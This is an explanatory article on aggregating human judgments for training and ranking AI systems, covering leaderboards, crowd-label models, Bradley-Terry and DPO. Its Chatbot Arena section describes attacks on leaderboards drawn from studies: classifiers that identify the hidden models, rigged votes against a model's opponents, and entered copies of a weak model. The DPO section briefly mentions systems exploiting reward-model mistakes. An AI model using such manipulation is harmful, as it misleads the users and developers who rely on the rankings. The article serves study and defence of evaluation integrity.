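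A method is strategyproof if no judge can ever gain by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. A theorem from the 1970s implies that a fully strategyproof method must either always follow the same judge or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, as a result, its worst-case outcome with *k* judges is at most 1/*k* as good for the group as the best possible one.

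Their alternative leaves judges a small incentive to lie. It estimates each judge's values separately and takes the median weight for each feature, such as brevity or warmth. It then picks the output that does best under the least favorable values consistent with the data. With *d* features and *n* answers from each judge, the most a judge can gain by lying is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so collecting four times as many answers halves it.

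This method loses accuracy in two ways. First, the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If three judges give warmth weights of 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0. This loss shrinks as √(*d*/*k*) as the number of judges, *k*, increases. Second, each judge's values are uncertain, and the upper bound on the resulting loss grows as *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of answers from each judge. A designer who doubles the number of judges needs four times as many answers from each to keep that bound the same.

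The guarantee also assumes that the system can produce any combination of features, such as a reply that is both as brief and as warm as possible. Real replies often involve a trade-off between features, as in the table. The results are mathematical, and it is not yet known how much the method would encourage real judges to be honest, few of whom know how a system uses their answers.

### Vote manipulation on chatbot leaderboards

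Public chatbot leaderboards are a good place to study strategic judges, because anyone can vote and a high rank is useful advertising. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and uses all the votes to score the models.

Hiding models' names from voters does little to stop a determined attacker. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on the words in replies to chosen prompts recognised a target model with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations, an attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-placed model to first, and had to submit about 206,000 prompts because the target model seldom came up.

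Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient attack in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. A model's score depends on how strong its opponents are, so an attacker can raise that score by voting for other models it has often beaten, even in matchups that don't include the model being promoted. In simulations that added votes to a record of about 1.7 million, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

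An attacker may be able to raise a model's rank without voting dishonestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated users who wrote prompts in whichever language best suited their favorite model, and left the resulting votes unchanged. They also simulated a company that entered up to ten copies of another model, chosen because it tended to lose to the company's model and beat its competitors. One model rose from 19th to 4th this way, although a rise of one to seven places was more typical. Dishonest voting moved models up by as many as 20 places, and combining the attacks moved them up by as many as 45. The largest gains from voting required up to 10,000 extra votes in a dataset of about 100,000, but many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000.

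Much smaller changes can decide which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes could change the top model. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that was two votes out of 57,477, and in both a GPT-4 model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4.

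This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched all the votes for the most influential ones, which an attacker casting new votes cannot do, and because a swap between two nearly tied models doesn't mean much. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall ranking. On average, making one model overtake another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes as making it overtake at all. Leaderboards could avoid much of the problem by reporting close results as ties.

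Defences can make an attack expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that the main cost of attacking an undefended site is $440, for building the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new one would cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 in total to move a model from fifth to first. Chatbot Arena already limited how often people could vote and was adding logins. It said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, and all of these studies used simulations, so the actual amount of manipulation is unknown.

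Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that models could move by up to five places in the rankings if 10% of votes were of poor quality, whether the voters were hostile or just careless.

### Judges who use AI

A paid judge can also pass the work to a chatbot. Some designers openly use models as graders, but secret use misleads the designer about how much evidence there is. If ten workers paste the same question into the same chatbot, their matching answers look like ten separate judgments but provide roughly as much evidence as one. Test questions may not catch these workers, because the chatbot may answer those correctly, and payments based on agreement would reward them.

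*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used a language model to help produce 33–46% of their summaries when they were asked to summarise 16 abstracts of medical papers. The estimate was based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier that detects AI-written text. It is old, and writing tasks are unusually easy to hand over to a language model, so it is a poor guide to how many people who rate or compare replies use one today.

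For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on projects to train OpenAI's models. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts show that some contractors use AI for this work, but they give no reliable figure for how common it is.

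Internal documents that Cox obtained forbid AI use, including Grammarly and AI translation. The contractors who check other people's work are also told not to use AI detectors, which the documents describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They may not explain their suspicions, in case evaluators learn what to hide. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but someone who naturally writes like a chatbot may never learn why they came under suspicion.

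Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately chose the worst one. The contractor doubted this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Random choices mostly dilute the other raters' answers, but reversed ones do more harm because each cancels out an honest answer.

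### Pay, time limits and instructions

Working conditions affect how much pay a judge loses by being careful. Suppose that comparing two long medical replies properly takes 20 minutes, but the system pays for only 12. A judge on $15 an hour who takes the full 20 minutes actually earns $9 an hour, while one who skims the replies or asks a chatbot can still earn $15.

Some American data workers describe conditions like these in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on a survey of 160 of them. The union's Alphabet branch ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Two-thirds spent at least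 three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, and workers' opinions of a time limit don't measure their accuracy, though workers are well placed to notice when they are rushing.

A communications expert who worked for a leading AI lab through a contracting platform gave a similar account to bianet, a Turkish news site. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who went over the limit were not paid for that task. The scoring criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. A judge in that position has to guess what the client wants, and two careful judges may guess differently. Higher pay would not fix this, but prompt answers to questions about the criteria might.

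Higher pay doesn't guarantee careful work either. International Business Times reports that some assignments paid more than $50 an hour on Project Lily, the OpenAI rating project whose guidelines a reviewer called contradictory. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox they had "felt no joy in the work" and needed "a little boost".

Mercor's reply to Cox was about detecting and removing people who break the rules, which does nothing about a time limit that is too short. Some disputes over conditions have gone to court. According to bianet, Scale AI, which runs the rating platform Outlier, agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time. To check whether their own time limits are too short, designers could give a random half of their judges more time and compare the two groups' results on hidden test questions.

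## Estimating a correct label from several judges

Even honest, careful judges disagree, so a designer who wants one label per case needs a rule for choosing it. The simplest rule is majority vote. If three of five doctors call a mole malignant, the label is "malignant".

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when a majority vote is likely to give the correct answer. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability *p* of answering correctly and that their answers are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the panel, and the probability approaches 100%. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three judges, 68% with five and about 98% with 101.

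If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. With judges who are right 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 2% of the time. This can happen with questions that mislead most people, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In most labelling tasks, though, it is less realistic to assume that judges are independent than to assume that each is right more than half the time.

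### Shared errors

How much a panel loses when its judges share mistakes depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation *ρ*, and one judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* equally accurate judges has an error variance of

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

A panel of *n* judges with correlation *ρ* is therefore worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred are worth about 3.3, and hiring more would add almost nothing.

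The formula applies to averages, but votes have a similar problem. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, but on 30% of cases they all copy the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. The correlation between any two judges is then 0.3. Even an enormous panel would get 9% of cases wrong, because everyone would copy a wrong answer on those cases.

### How many amateurs match an expert

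In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether several cheap judges could replace an expert. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do five language tasks and collected ten answers for each item. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative each headline was overall.

For the six emotions, one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.42 for a single worker. Averaging several workers' ratings raised the correlation, and across all seven ratings it took four workers on average to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.69 against the expert's 0.71.

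All 7,000 ratings cost $2, a price that is now mainly of historical interest. Workers in 2008 had no chatbots to answer for them, so their answers were more likely to be independent than those of workers today.

In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one passage, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, by nine votes to one. The expert label wrongly identified him as the head of a company. Since expert labels can be wrong too, a lopsided vote against one is a good reason to check it.

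### Weighting judges by accuracy

Majority vote ignores the fact that some judges are better than others. Suppose a case is equally likely to be a yes or a no. A judge who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two judges who are right 60% of the time say no. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is yes:

- The first judge's yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9.
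- Each no multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.
- The odds end up at 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The majority is therefore probably wrong. It would take six of the weaker judges to outweigh the stronger one. The starting odds also matter, because if only one case in ten is a yes, the same three answers give a 31% chance that the correct label is yes.

Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a weighted vote, in which a judge with accuracy *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weight is 2.20 for a judge who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses.

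A single accuracy figure may not show that one of a judge's answers is stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a cautious dermatologist says "malignant" for 95% of malignant moles and for 30% of benign ones. When she says "malignant", the odds of cancer go up by a factor of about 3 (0.95/0.30). When she says "benign", they fall by a factor of 14 (0.70/0.05), so "benign" is much stronger evidence from her than "malignant".

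A designer with enough test questions can count how often each judge makes each kind of error. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes using these error rates to combine votes as the optimal method, and the Dawid-Skene model as an approximation when no answers are known.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working on patient records, where doctors' entries contain errors and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each judge a table of error rates, now usually called a confusion matrix. For each possible true label, the table contains the probability that the judge gives each answer. If the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, the probability of the answers recorded for a case is

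Σₜ *π*ₜ × ∏ⱼ *C*ⱼ(*t*, *y*ⱼ)

where *π*ₜ is the share of cases whose true label is *t*, and *C*ⱼ(*t*, *y*ⱼ) is the probability that judge *j* gives the answer *y*ⱼ when the truth is *t*. The aim is to find the shares and error rates that make all the recorded answers as probable as possible.

This looks circular, because finding the error rates requires the true labels, and finding the labels requires the error rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

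1. Start with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and count each judge's errors.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability of each label for each case, as in the example with three judges.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities, counting a case that is 80% likely to be a yes as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. Stop when the figures settle.

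Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". No round makes the recorded answers less probable under the model, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than those close to it and not the best overall.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla each label the same 100 scans as clear or not. They all agree on 44 scans. Carla alone disagrees on 30, Ben on 14 and Ada on 12. If we treat the majority label as correct, Ada is right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Carla 70%.

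For simplicity, we assume that half the scans are clear and that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. One round of EM changes the estimates to about 86%, 84% and 63%, and further rounds gradually bring them to 90%, 80% and 60%. At those accuracies, Ada is probably right even when both other judges disagree with her, so the best rule is to follow her every time. This gives the right label for 90% of scans, compared with 87.6% for majority vote. The gain is small, and in this example the designer could have got the same result by hiring only Ada.

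### Hard cases

The Dawid-Skene model treats all cases with the same true label as equally difficult. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model called GLAD. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that a judge is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the judge's ability and *β* is how easy the case is. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1, but only 62% of the time when *β* is 0.25. A judge who has the two labels the wrong way round gets a negative ability, and the model then counts their votes in reverse.

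Whitehill and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to distinguish smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs, a distinction that is hard even for trained experts. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts for 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority vote (a difference of ten photographs) and 64% for labelling every smile "social".

They also ran a simulation with 50 judges in which half the images were hard. GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper says there were 25 good judges for every bad one, but a majority of such a panel would almost never be wrong, so the ratio is probably reversed. If so, the result applies to a panel of mostly bad judges.

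GLAD can't represent a trick question, one that most competent judges get wrong, because the accuracy of a judge with positive ability falls toward 50% as a case gets harder but never below it. Item response models, which come from educational testing, can allow for such questions by subtracting difficulty from ability.

### When the error rates cannot be identified

The accuracies of Ada, Ben and Carla can be worked out without known answers because they determine how often each pair agrees. If two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* make independent errors, then

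2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Three judges give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, but two judges give only one equation for two unknowns. Ada and Ben agree on 74% of scans, which would fit accuracies of 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or about 85% each. We couldn't determine which pair is right, however much more data we collected from the same two judges.

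Even with three judges, the agreement rates fit two solutions. The same rates would occur if Ada were right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carla 40%, and every correct label were reversed. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues point out in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) that item response models have the same symmetry. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the sensible solution, unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

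Shared errors are a more serious problem because the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If Ben and Carla copied their labels from the same chatbot, they would always agree, and the model would rate them as excellent judges and Ada as the weak one.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows how much this can matter when the judges are AI models. On the multiple-choice exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, majority vote was right 62.4% of the time and the Dawid-Skene model only 50.0%. A method that corrected for the dependence between models reached about 71% without using any known answers. But on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, none of the methods beat majority vote.

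A few known answers rule out the reversed solution and can reveal judges who agree on wrong answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a paper about a dataset of labelled videos, fixes the labels for a trusted subset before running EM and sets the judges' starting error rates from their errors on that subset.

### How much the models help

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that the Dawid-Skene model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote in simulations. The votes were independent, as the model assumes. When none of the judges was adversarial, the advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points.

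Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of real labels for which they also had trusted answers. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. "Best" is the highest score of any method they tested, including item response models.

| Task | Answers per case | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
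| Music genres | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| Everyday photos (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Everyday photos (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

The models helped most with music genres, where judges' accuracy varied most. The majority label was correct for 69.7% of the music clips, less than the average judge's accuracy of 73.3%, presumably because some of the judges who labelled the most clips were among the less accurate. The judges of the everyday photos were all fairly accurate, so the models had little to correct. For lookalike animals, the best methods accounted for each judge's tendency to confuse particular species, which GLAD does not.

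Item response models scored highest on four of the six tasks, but usually by small margins. A designer with good judges loses little by using majority vote. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some judges' answers about the animals with random ones, the models' advantage over majority vote grew with the number of judges whose answers were replaced.

### When disagreement is not error

All these models assume that each case has one correct label and that anyone who gives a different one has made a mistake. This is reasonable for a mole that a surgeon will later biopsy. But two attentive people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive, because the joke is ambiguous or because they have different standards. A model that estimates reliability from agreement will give less weight to the person whose view is less common. Wullschleger and colleagues themselves warn that ability scores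 could be biased against people who hold valid minority views.

An alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers. If three of five people call a joke offensive, it is recorded as "60% offensive", which is often called a soft label. This share differs from the probability that a label is correct, which a model like Dawid-Skene calculates. Suppose 100 judges, each assumed to be right 60% of the time, split 55 to 45. The vote share is 55%, but from even starting odds the probability that the majority is right is about 98%. With more judges and the same percentage split, that probability approaches 100% while the vote share stays at 55%. A designer who wants to know what people think of the joke needs the vote share, and would be misled by the 98%.

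Vote shares can also be better training data than majority labels, even when there is a correct answer. Wullschleger and colleagues trained one image classifier on the majority labels for the CIFAR10H photos and another on the vote shares. The classifier trained on vote shares had an F1 score of 0.909, compared with 0.885 for the one trained on majority labels and 0.889 for one trained on the trusted labels. A likely reason is that vote shares keep information that a single label leaves out. If a fifth of people take a blurred dog for a cat, the photo probably does look a bit like a cat.

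But those photos had about 51 answers each. With three answers, a vote share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one careless click changes it by a third. Vote shares made the classifier slightly less accurate on lookalike animals, which had five answers each, and worsened its Brier score from 0.276 to 0.316. They improved the Brier score on only three of the six tasks. These comparisons are tentative because the researchers did not tune the training settings for each method.

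A soft label gives careless answers the same weight as considered ones. Repeating some questions can help tell the two apart, and giving judges more context can resolve some disagreements caused by missing information. Disagreement caused by different preferences or political loyalties requires different rules for combining answers.

### Estimating reliability in preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene model to people's choices between chatbot replies, which usually have no reference answer. They object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote for a reply the same as a 5–0 vote.

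The RGPO method gives each comparison one of three true labels, either that the first reply is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. EM estimates the labels and each judge's error rates. RGPO then drops the ties and weights each remaining comparison by how far the reliable judges agreed. With the scaling constant in its formula set to 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable judges gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

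Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 judges. They trained a small Llama 3 model with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen replies without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 43.7% with ordinary training and 46.6% with RGPO. With a small Qwen model, the win rate was slightly lower with RGPO (77.1%) than with ordinary training (78.2%).

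Most of the gain for Llama came from estimating the labels. The weights alone gave 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Estimating the labels also changed which comparisons the model learned from, because it raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Dropping the comparisons that judges said they were least confident about gave 45.2% and achieved about half of the full improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing close calls, which doesn't require knowing which judges are reliable.

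The reliability scores should be interpreted cautiously. Most of the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had judged very few comparisons, so their estimates were unstable. Huang and colleagues say that judges who saw many ambiguous comparisons will not be unfairly penalised, but their model has no term for difficulty, so these judges could still get unfairly low scores. HelpSteer2, the other dataset they used, had no judge identities. They used the position of each answer in the data instead, so one "judge" may have been many people.

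Huang and colleagues write that the "true preference" is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But a judge who consistently prefers short replies when the rest of the panel prefers long ones gets a low reliability score and has less influence on the trained model. The benchmarks cannot show whether that judge was careless, because both use AI models as graders and neither includes feedback on the result from judges whose votes were given less weight.

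## Turning comparisons into a preference model

A company that trains a chatbot on people's choices needs a preference model, which predicts the option a judge would choose. Without one, it has no judgments for the new replies the chatbot will write, because nobody has compared them. The usual starting point is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and lists the World Chess Federation among its users.

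### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose each option has a positive strength *w*, and people choose option *i* over option *j* with probability *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ). A reply with three times the strength of its rival then wins 75% of the time. If we write each strength as e^*s*, where *s* is the option's score, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by *w*ᵢ, we get

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

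The predicted probability that a person prefers one item to another is the logistic function of the first item's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The main difference from Thurstone's method is that the curve is logistic instead of normal.

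We fit the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If judges chose *i* over *j* on *n*ᵢⱼ occasions, the log-likelihood is the sum of *n*ᵢⱼ × ln P(*i* over *j*) over all pairs, counting each pair in both directions. Maximising this sum is a form of logistic regression, which standard software can do.

Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three replies, A, B and C. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 70 times. Giving all three replies the same score yields a log-likelihood of −208. The best scores, 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C, raise it to −186. They predict that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C 76% of the time.

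The predictions miss because no set of scores can match all three results. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 84% of the time. The best scores still make every option's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. For example, the model predicts 140 wins for A (64 + 76), which is the number A actually had.

### Scores on a leaderboard

Chatbot leaderboards use the model directly, treating each chatbot as a player and each vote as a match. By January 2024, about 90,000 users of one such site, Chatbot Arena, had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 chatbots (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site first used Elo ratings, as chess does. Elo ratings change after every match, so the final scores depend on the order of the votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, announced in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023)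 that it was switching to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which gave much more stable ratings. Arena's *FAQ* still describes this method.

The site rescales the scores to look like chess ratings. The code reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) uses powers of 10 and a scale of 400, so a model rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of winning, or a 91% chance. One unit of the original score is about 174 points. In a 2026 list of the best chatbots at each price, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506, Gemini 3.8 Flash 1493 and gpt-oss-20b 1317. Claude would therefore be expected to win 52% of votes against Gemini and 75% against gpt-oss-20b.

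The site shows voters closely matched chatbots more often, because votes on those pairs are the most informative. To stop these pairs from dominating the fit, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one divided by the probability of showing that pair. If one pair appears three times as often as another, each vote on it counts a third as much.

The other adjustment is for style. LMSYS (2024) added terms to the regression for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Suppose one chatbot beats another 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41, but its longer replies account for 0.30 of that. If the replies were equally long, the gap would be 0.11 and it would win only 53% of votes. The adjustment could remove too much, since some replies are longer because they contain more useful information.

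Each score also has a margin of error, which gives a range of plausible scores. Chiang and colleagues set a chatbot's rank at one plus the number of chatbots whose whole range lies above its own. *Arena-Rank*, which released the site's code under its later name, LMArena, gives scores from a set of 2025 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with a range of 1118 to 1131, while Grok 4's range was 1078 to 1108 and o3's was 1073 to 1086. Under the rule, Grok 4, o3 and three other chatbots tie for second, because only Gemini's range lies wholly above theirs. LMArena has since started to show each chatbot's position by score alongside the range of ranks it could hold given the uncertainty.

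### Training a language model on comparisons

A leaderboard only has to score a fixed list of chatbots, each with thousands of votes. In training, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, the "players" are combinations of a prompt and a reply. Most of these appear in few comparisons or none, so the model has to predict their scores from the text.

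Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, outline the usual procedure:

1. Train a language model on examples of good replies. This is the starting model.
2. Have it write two replies to each of many prompts, and ask people which is better.
3. Fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the reply's score.
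4. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for departing from the starting model.

The reward model learns by minimising −ln P(chosen over rejected), where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. If it scores the chosen reply at 2 and the rejected one at 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's.

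The last step maximises

(average score) − *β* × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the probabilities of different replies have moved, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model might produce the same high-scoring reply every time. The penalty limits how far a system can exploit mistakes in its reward model but does not correct them.

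The best solution can be calculated exactly by multiplying each reply's original probability by e^(score/*β*) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the starting model writes reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and B's score is 2 points higher. With *β* = 1, the trained model should write B 45% of the time. A weaker penalty of 0.5 raises this to 86%, and a stronger one of 2 lowers it to 23%.

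In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3 in 2022 to create InstructGPT. Judges preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact formula also works in reverse. If we know how training changed a reply's probability, we can work out the score that would have justified the change:

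score = *β* ln(new probability / original probability) + *β* ln *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Calculating it would require a sum over every possible reply. But *Z* is the same for any two replies to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so *Z* cancels out. The predicted probability that a judge chooses one reply over another then depends only on how much training has changed the language model's probability of producing each. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the judges' recorded choices as likely as possible.

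Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. With *β* = 1, the implied gap in scores is ln 4 = 1.39, so the formula predicts that 80% of judges would choose the first reply. With *β* = 0.1, the gap is only 0.14 and the prediction is 53%. At this *β*, training would have to change the probabilities much more for the prediction to reach 80%.

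DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their tests on summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment, DPO did at least as well as the standard procedure, but the models had no more than 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable.

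Researchers were still using both approaches in 2026. Huang and colleagues, who weighted comparisons by judges' reliability, used DPO, while Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, fitted separate reward models. The largest developers' methods are harder to establish. Pan and colleagues write that learning from human feedback underpins the training of GPT-6, Claude 5 and GLM-5, but their account is second-hand, and they do not specify how much of the feedback consists of human comparisons or whether the companies use DPO. Project Lily indicates that OpenAI was still collecting human ratings in September 2026. Pan and colleagues also note that comparisons are often hard to collect in a real product because users have to read several replies, while clicks and likes on single replies come from ordinary use.

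### One score for judges who differ

DPO and reward models both assume that each reply has a single score and that judges depart from it only at random. These assumptions fail when people want different things.

Suppose 60% of users favour reply A by one unit of satisfaction, and 40% favour reply B by ten. If we count each user's less preferred reply as zero, the average satisfaction is 0.6 with A and 4 with B. If each user picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and its score in the fitted model is ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than B's. The choices would be the same if the 40% favoured B by a tenth of a unit.

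The result depends on judges always picking their favourite. If they instead chose at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group would choose A only 73% of the time and the second group would almost never choose it. A would win 44% of the votes overall, and B would rank first. Random choices can therefore convey some information about how strongly people feel, but not always enough to rank the options by average satisfaction. If the first group favoured A by three units, A would win 57% of the votes and rank first, although average satisfaction with B would still be more than twice as high.

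*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but leaves poorer students without information they need to afford college.

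They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. As in the three-reply example, each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an option with more actual wins must get a higher score.

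The Borda count can choose a reply other than the one most judges rank first. If 60% of judges rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins, even though most judges prefer A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.5 |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

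B ranks first, even though 60% of the judges prefer A to B. Without C, A would rank first, so the choice of replies to compare can change which of the others scores best. The simulated company took advantage of something similar when it entered copies of a weak chatbot on a leaderboard to help its own model. Judges can also manipulate the ranking. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

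A single score sometimes works. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option. That might be roughly true of small differences in taste about wording, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant, which most users find slightly unhelpful and a few find extremely valuable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

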